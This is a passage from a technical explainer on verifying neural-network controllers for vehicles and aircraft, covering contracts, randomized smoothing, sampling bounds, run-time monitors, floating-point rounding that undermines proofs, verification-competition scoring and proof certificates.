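If δ is no larger than r, then 0.9r + 0.1δ is no larger than r either. So if the assumption holds at the start, by induction it holds in every period. The verifier has to analyse the network only once, over the range from −r to r. Engineers can later replace the network with any other that meets the same contract.

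The result applies to the whole system only if other parts of the system guarantee every assumption, over at least the same set of values. Hsieh and colleagues' lane-keeping proof relies on such an assumption about the perception network, which has not been proved.

A contract also has to be simple enough to write down, and simplifying it can lose relationships between values, just as boxes do. The speed error in this example is one number with a clear meaning, but thousands of numbers pass between the layers of a large driving policy, and nobody knows what a useful contract for them would be. Policies that pass on object positions or lane boundaries look more suitable for contracts.

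### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for a modified controller, which runs the network on many copies of its input, each with random noise added, and combines the results. For discrete advisories, it returns the one the network chooses most often.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each input value, and the most common advisory has probability p, greater than one half. The same advisory is then the most common for every input within Euclidean distance

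$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A probability of 84% gives a radius of about σ, and 97.7% gives about 2σ. The theorem holds for any network, however large, because it uses only the properties of the noise.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so it must be estimated from samples. If the network chooses the same advisory in all of N noisy runs, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least $0.001^{1/N}$. With 100,000 runs, this gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million runs, even if they all agreed.

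For a continuous command between a and b, the modified controller returns the average command. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance d, this average changes by at most

$$\frac{(b-a)\,d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

With a command between −1 and 1, σ = 0.25 and d = 0.1, the limit is 0.32. The limit holds for the exact average, and estimating that average from a finite number of runs adds some error.

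*Position* (2025), a paper on what robustness certificates mean for security, notes that the radius is the same in every direction, whereas interval bounds can show that a network is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. To cover a pixel box, a ball must reach its corners. If each value in a 224 by 224 colour image can change by one brightness step, the ball needs a radius of about 1.5. With 100,000 runs, that requires a σ of at least 0.4, or about 100 brightness steps of noise. Few networks could steer by images this noisy without being trained on noisy images.

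A smoothing certificate can't replace a worst-case proof of the original controller, because it covers only the averaged one. To use the averaged controller, the vehicle would have to run the network many times in each control period, and the result from this finite sample could occasionally be wrong. The risk of error also grows with the number of certificates. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of fifty is wrong can be as high as 5%.

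### Bounds from random samples

Sampling can also produce a range for the original controller's command. In their report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues describe one such method in NNV, based on conformal prediction. It can handle larger networks and input sets than NNV's star sets can, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. The method is also the only part of NNV that uses a GPU.

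The simplest form of conformal prediction draws N inputs at random from the perturbation set, measures how far the controller's command for each is from a reference value, and takes the largest distance as the bound. The distance for one more input drawn the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 distances, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most 1/(N + 1).

This probability is an average over all possible samples, and an unlucky sample gives a worse bound. One can instead require 99.9% confidence that at most one new input in 10,000 exceeds the bound. This takes about 69,000 runs, regardless of the network's size or number of inputs.

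The inputs that exceed the bound may be the ones that matter. Consider a command $a \cdot x$ with 150,528 inputs and coefficients of size 0.001, and let each input vary by up to one brightness step. If the input changes are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the largest change in the command among 69,000 samples would be about 0.004. If every input changes in the worst direction, the command changes by 0.59, about 150 times as much.

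Both numbers are correct. The first is useful if the real disturbance is independent sensor noise with the same distribution as the samples. It is of little use for predicting the effect of an attacker, or of a smudge or shadow that changes many pixels together. For the same reason, a probabilistic method can report "proved" when a counterexample exists, as NNV probably did on the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

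### Monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can put a small program called a run-time monitor between a large policy and the vehicle. The monitor checks each command before the vehicle carries it out. If a command could lead to an unsafe state, a simple fallback controller takes over. The proof then has to cover only the monitor, the fallback controller and the vehicle, not the policy.

In the cruise control benchmark, for example, the gap stays safe if the command never exceeds 0.8 metres per second squared. One line of code capping the command at 0.8 would therefore guarantee a safe gap for any network. It would also prevent the car from accelerating harder on an empty road, so a practical monitor should intervene only when necessary.

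Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and the fallback controller brakes at a rate b. The monitor accepts an acceleration a for the next control period of length T only if the car can still stop afterwards:

$$d - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 \ \ge\ \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with an acceleration of 2 m/s², braking at 6 m/s² and a period of 0.1 seconds, the car needs about 36 metres. If the monitor rejects a command, the fallback controller brakes immediately, and the previous check guarantees that there is enough room to stop. By induction, a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle, and engineers can change the policy without repeating the proof.

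The proof depends on several assumptions. If the distance measurement can be wrong by half a metre and the speed by 0.1 metres per second, the monitor has to require a distance of almost 37 metres. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the car needs about 70 metres, and a monitor designed for dry conditions would intervene too late. If the obstacle is moving, the monitor also needs a limit on how the obstacle can move. The proof also assumes that the monitor and the brakes respond in time.

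Accurate perception is the hardest assumption to justify. A monitor can't protect the car from an obstacle that the sensors miss. If the monitor gets its distances from the same camera network as the policy, one mistake by that network can cause errors in both. A separate radar makes this less likely, but someone still has to show how reliable the radar is.

The fallback controller must also have a safe action available in every state where it might take over. The hybrid version of ACAS Xu meets a similar need by keeping the original look-up tables for situations where PyRAT couldn't validate the network. A car has no such tables, and stopping can be dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing. Guan and colleagues still list run-time safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving in 2026.

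## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

The proofs described so far treat a controller as a function on real numbers. The computer in a vehicle usually works with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds its results and computes a slightly different function. The verifier is also a program, and it may round incorrectly or contain bugs.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce.

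### Why the order of a sum matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a neuron adds the terms 4, 4, 2, 1000 and −1000. In this order, the partial sums are 8, 10, 1010 and 10. None of them needs rounding, so the answer of 10 is exact. If the computer starts with 1000 instead, adding 4 gives 1004, which it rounds back to 1000. It loses the other 4 and the 2 in the same way, so adding −1000 last gives 0.

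Single precision, a common 32-bit floating-point format, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Evaluated from left to right, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Most errors are much smaller than this. Each single-precision addition has a relative error of at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The error in a sum of n terms is at most about n times that fraction of the sum of their absolute values. For a neuron with 20 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, this bound is about 0.00001, which hardly matters if the tolerance on the command is 0.2. For a neuron that reads all 150,528 values of a colour image, the bound is 0.9% of the sum of absolute values, although real errors partly cancel and are usually far smaller. Even a tiny error can change which discrete advisory the network selects if two scores are nearly equal.

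Engineers rarely choose the order of the arithmetic themselves. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors, and a software library may merge several operations into one. *TAO* (2025) lists both, along with GPU scheduling, as reasons the same network can give different results.

Rounding can also make an abstract transformer unsound. The activation function SoftSign, z/(1 + |z|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. A box computed from only the two ends of the input interval could then miss the output for an input between them.

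### Images that contradicted a proof

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can make a verified claim false. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on one network for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. For 32 images from each dataset, they changed the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then searched the perturbation set for an image that the running network put in a different class.

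The test covered five ways of computing a convolution, 320 cases in all, and found a contradiction in 82. One fast but less accurate algorithm accounted for 32 of the 82. The images were at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so 82 in 320 isn't the failure rate to expect on ordinary images.

CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the adjusted ones, so its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong. The network's two scores differed by only about $10^{-7}$, so rounding could reverse their order.

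Proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999 leaves a margin for rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin guarantees nothing by itself, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. A margin helps if someone has bounded the rounding error of the program that will run.

### Rounding outwards

DeepZ and PyRAT account for rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding outwards. Singh and colleagues explain that every coefficient of a zonotope in DeepZ is an interval. DeepZ rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds small error terms because the order of additions affects the result.

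With three digits, one third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. In the sum that starts with 1000, adding the first 4 gives a range of 1000 to 1010. Adding the second 4 widens it to 1000 to 1020, and adding the 2 widens it to 1000 to 1030. Subtracting 1000 leaves a range of 0 to 30, which contains both the exact answer, 10, and the computed answer, 0.

The protection takes extra computation. PyRAT's sound mode runs only on a CPU, and Lemesle and colleagues note that users can turn it off for speed. In the 2026 competition PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, so some of its results there may lack this protection.

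Even with outward rounding, the verifier's bounds can miss the program's result if the two add terms in different orders. If the verifier adds the terms in the first order, every partial sum is exact and the range contains only 10, but a program that starts with 1000 returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed program if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the program may add in any order, then for some sums a verifier that uses the wrong order will produce bounds that miss a possible result. Sorting the terms by size doesn't solve this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard.

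To test real verifiers, researchers added neurons to a digit classifier that detect the numerical precision or the order of additions and change the network's answers depending on what they detect. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images normally and on 0.11% when these neurons were triggered. One version, running in PyTorch on a GPU, failed on single images but worked on batches of ten. With a different library on a CPU, the reverse happened.

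None of the eight verifiers tested, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, caught every hidden change. All eight missed the version that detects numerical precision and the hardest of those that detect the order of operations, although that order-detecting version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, so the experiment matters most to someone who receives a network from a supplier they don't trust. An engineer who trained the controller should worry more about a proof that succeeds with almost no margin.

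### Matching the program to the proof

One solution is to fix the precision and order of operations in the vehicle and make the verifier follow them exactly. According to *TAO*, software that always gives the same result exists, but it reduces performance and takes considerable engineering work. Another solution is to verify the program's code directly, though earlier attempts had mixed results, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the gap between the proof and the running program for certificates based on a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

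Using integers avoids much of the problem, because integer addition gives the same answer in any order as long as the numbers don't become too large for the format. Jia and Rinard suggest this kind of arithmetic, as do Szász and colleagues, and the 8-bit ACAS Xu networks that PyRAT checked already use it.

Converting a trained network to integers rounds its weights, which changes the function, so the proof must use the rounded weights. In Tsao's small network from the first section, the lowest possible output is 0.64. Rounding every weight to the nearest eighth (0.8 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.625, for example) lowers that minimum to about 0.61. The rounded network therefore violates a requirement that the output never fall below 0.62, which the original network meets.

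### One counterexample on two machines

In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by at most 0.000001.

| Tool | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, with tolerance | Accepted proofs, no tolerance | Accepted proofs, with tolerance |
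|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |

The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted proofs that had counted as correct. Each tool therefore gained exactly as many wrong answers as it lost accepted proofs.

The tolerance can make a correct proof count as wrong, so the increase of 18 over the first count doesn't mean that CORA has 18 more bugs. Suppose a command must stay at or below 2.5 and its true maximum is 2.4999995. A verifier is correct if it proves that the command meets this limit. But if another tool submits the input that produces 2.4999995, the tolerance makes that input a valid counterexample, and the proof counts as wrong.

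Without a tolerance, a false proof can also go unpenalised, for example if the true maximum is 2.5000005 but the organisers' machine computes 2.5. The count also includes counterexamples that a tool claimed but failed to supply. Some of the errors are probably real, since NNV and SobolBox both rely partly on sampling.

The organisers changed the rules for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample now counts against another tool's proof only if it violates the property, with no tolerance, when a fixed reference program runs the network on a CPU. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points but can't overturn a proof. Borderline cases may still depend on how the reference program rounds.

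The number of wrong answers was again hard to interpret in 2026. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples. Such a bug can turn a correct result into a wrong answer even when the verification itself has no error.

### Testing the verifiers

Benchmarks with few known counterexamples rarely expose false proofs. According to its designers, the vision transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound tools for this reason. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of the problems have counterexamples, which were kept deliberately.

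*SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Its designers trained the networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and robust answers almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks would miss the errors. The collection revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. In the version used in the 2025 competition, every property is false, so a claimed proof almost certainly means that the verifier has a bug.

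A tool could pass that test by never claiming a proof. SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logic puzzles with known answers, also contains 50 true properties, so such a tool would solve at most half of it. But its networks have a single fully connected hidden layer, so the benchmark can't expose a bug in the code for convolutions or attention.

Developers can also test a verifier without knowing the correct answers in advance. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie inside the computed bounds. If a value falls outside by more than rounding can explain, the bounds are wrong.

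These tests matter more as verifiers become quicker to write. The AI programming tool Claude Code largely wrote Vibecheck over two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with no wrong answers listed. Its record across thousands of problems is good evidence that it works correctly, but like any testing, it can't rule out a bug on the next problem.

### Proofs that a small program can check

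A verifier could instead return a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-input controller, whose command must never exceed 2.5, the certificate could list the three cases from the section on exact verification:

| Case | Upper bound on the command | Facts to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 \ge 0$, $h_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | $x_1 \le 1$, twice | 2 |
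| $h_1 \ge 0$, $h_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ | 2 |
| $h_1 \le 0$ | $0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 1$ | Half of $x_1 \le 1$ and half of $-x_2 \le 1$ | 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each upper bound follows from the network's weights, and that the arithmetic is correct. It can use exact fractions, which removes rounding from the proof. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers, so a bug in the verifier's search or GPU code can't make a correct checker accept a false proof.

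The difficulty is the size of the certificate, which needs an entry for every box the verifier examines. If an entry takes one kilobyte, the 52,000 boxes that α,β-CROWN examined for a typical ACAS Xu proof would need about 52 megabytes. The 1.1 billion boxes in the hardest quadrotor proof would need 1.1 terabytes, and the checker would have to go through all of them.

Ladner and colleagues cite several papers on producing proof certificates, including one by NeuralSAT's developers, and say that requiring them is a long-term goal for the competition. A certificate in exact arithmetic still applies to the real-number function, so it protects against faults in the verifier but not against rounding in the vehicle's computer.

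### Evidence for aviation

Aircraft makers need a certification authority's approval before they can use a neural network for a safety-critical function. Collins Aerospace, whose benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components appears in the competition, says this approval requires high-assurance design and verification methods. In its description of the benchmark, reported by Kaulen and colleagues, the company calls checking a trained network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functions. It cites *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a 2023 report it produced with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

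The benchmark includes other properties besides robustness. Its monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. Its "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. If two of these expected ranges don't overlap, the if-then properties also rule out a network that always returns the same estimate.

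These proofs apply to the network file that the verifier reads. An aircraft runs a compiled program on a particular processor, so the applicant would also need to show that the program's outputs match the network's closely enough for the proof to apply to the program. That should be easier with integer arithmetic, or with a fixed order of operations and a proven limit on the rounding error, than with a GPU whose order of additions can change between runs.
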